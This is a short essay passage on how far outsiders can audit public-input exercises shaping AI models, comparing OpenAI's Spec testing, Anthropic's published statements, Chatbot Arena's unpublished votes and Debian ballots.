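In the two public exercises, outsiders can examine what people said much more easily than what the company did with it. OpenAI's models are available to the public, so anyone can test whether they follow a rule in the Spec. But if a model breaks the rule, the tester can't tell whether the public's rankings, the internal review or some unrelated part of training caused it.

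Participants are slightly better placed to notice a corrupted input. Someone who remembers the wording of her statement could look for it in Anthropic's published data, much as a Debian member looks for her own ballot. A visitor to Arena usually can't do the same, because most votes are never published.
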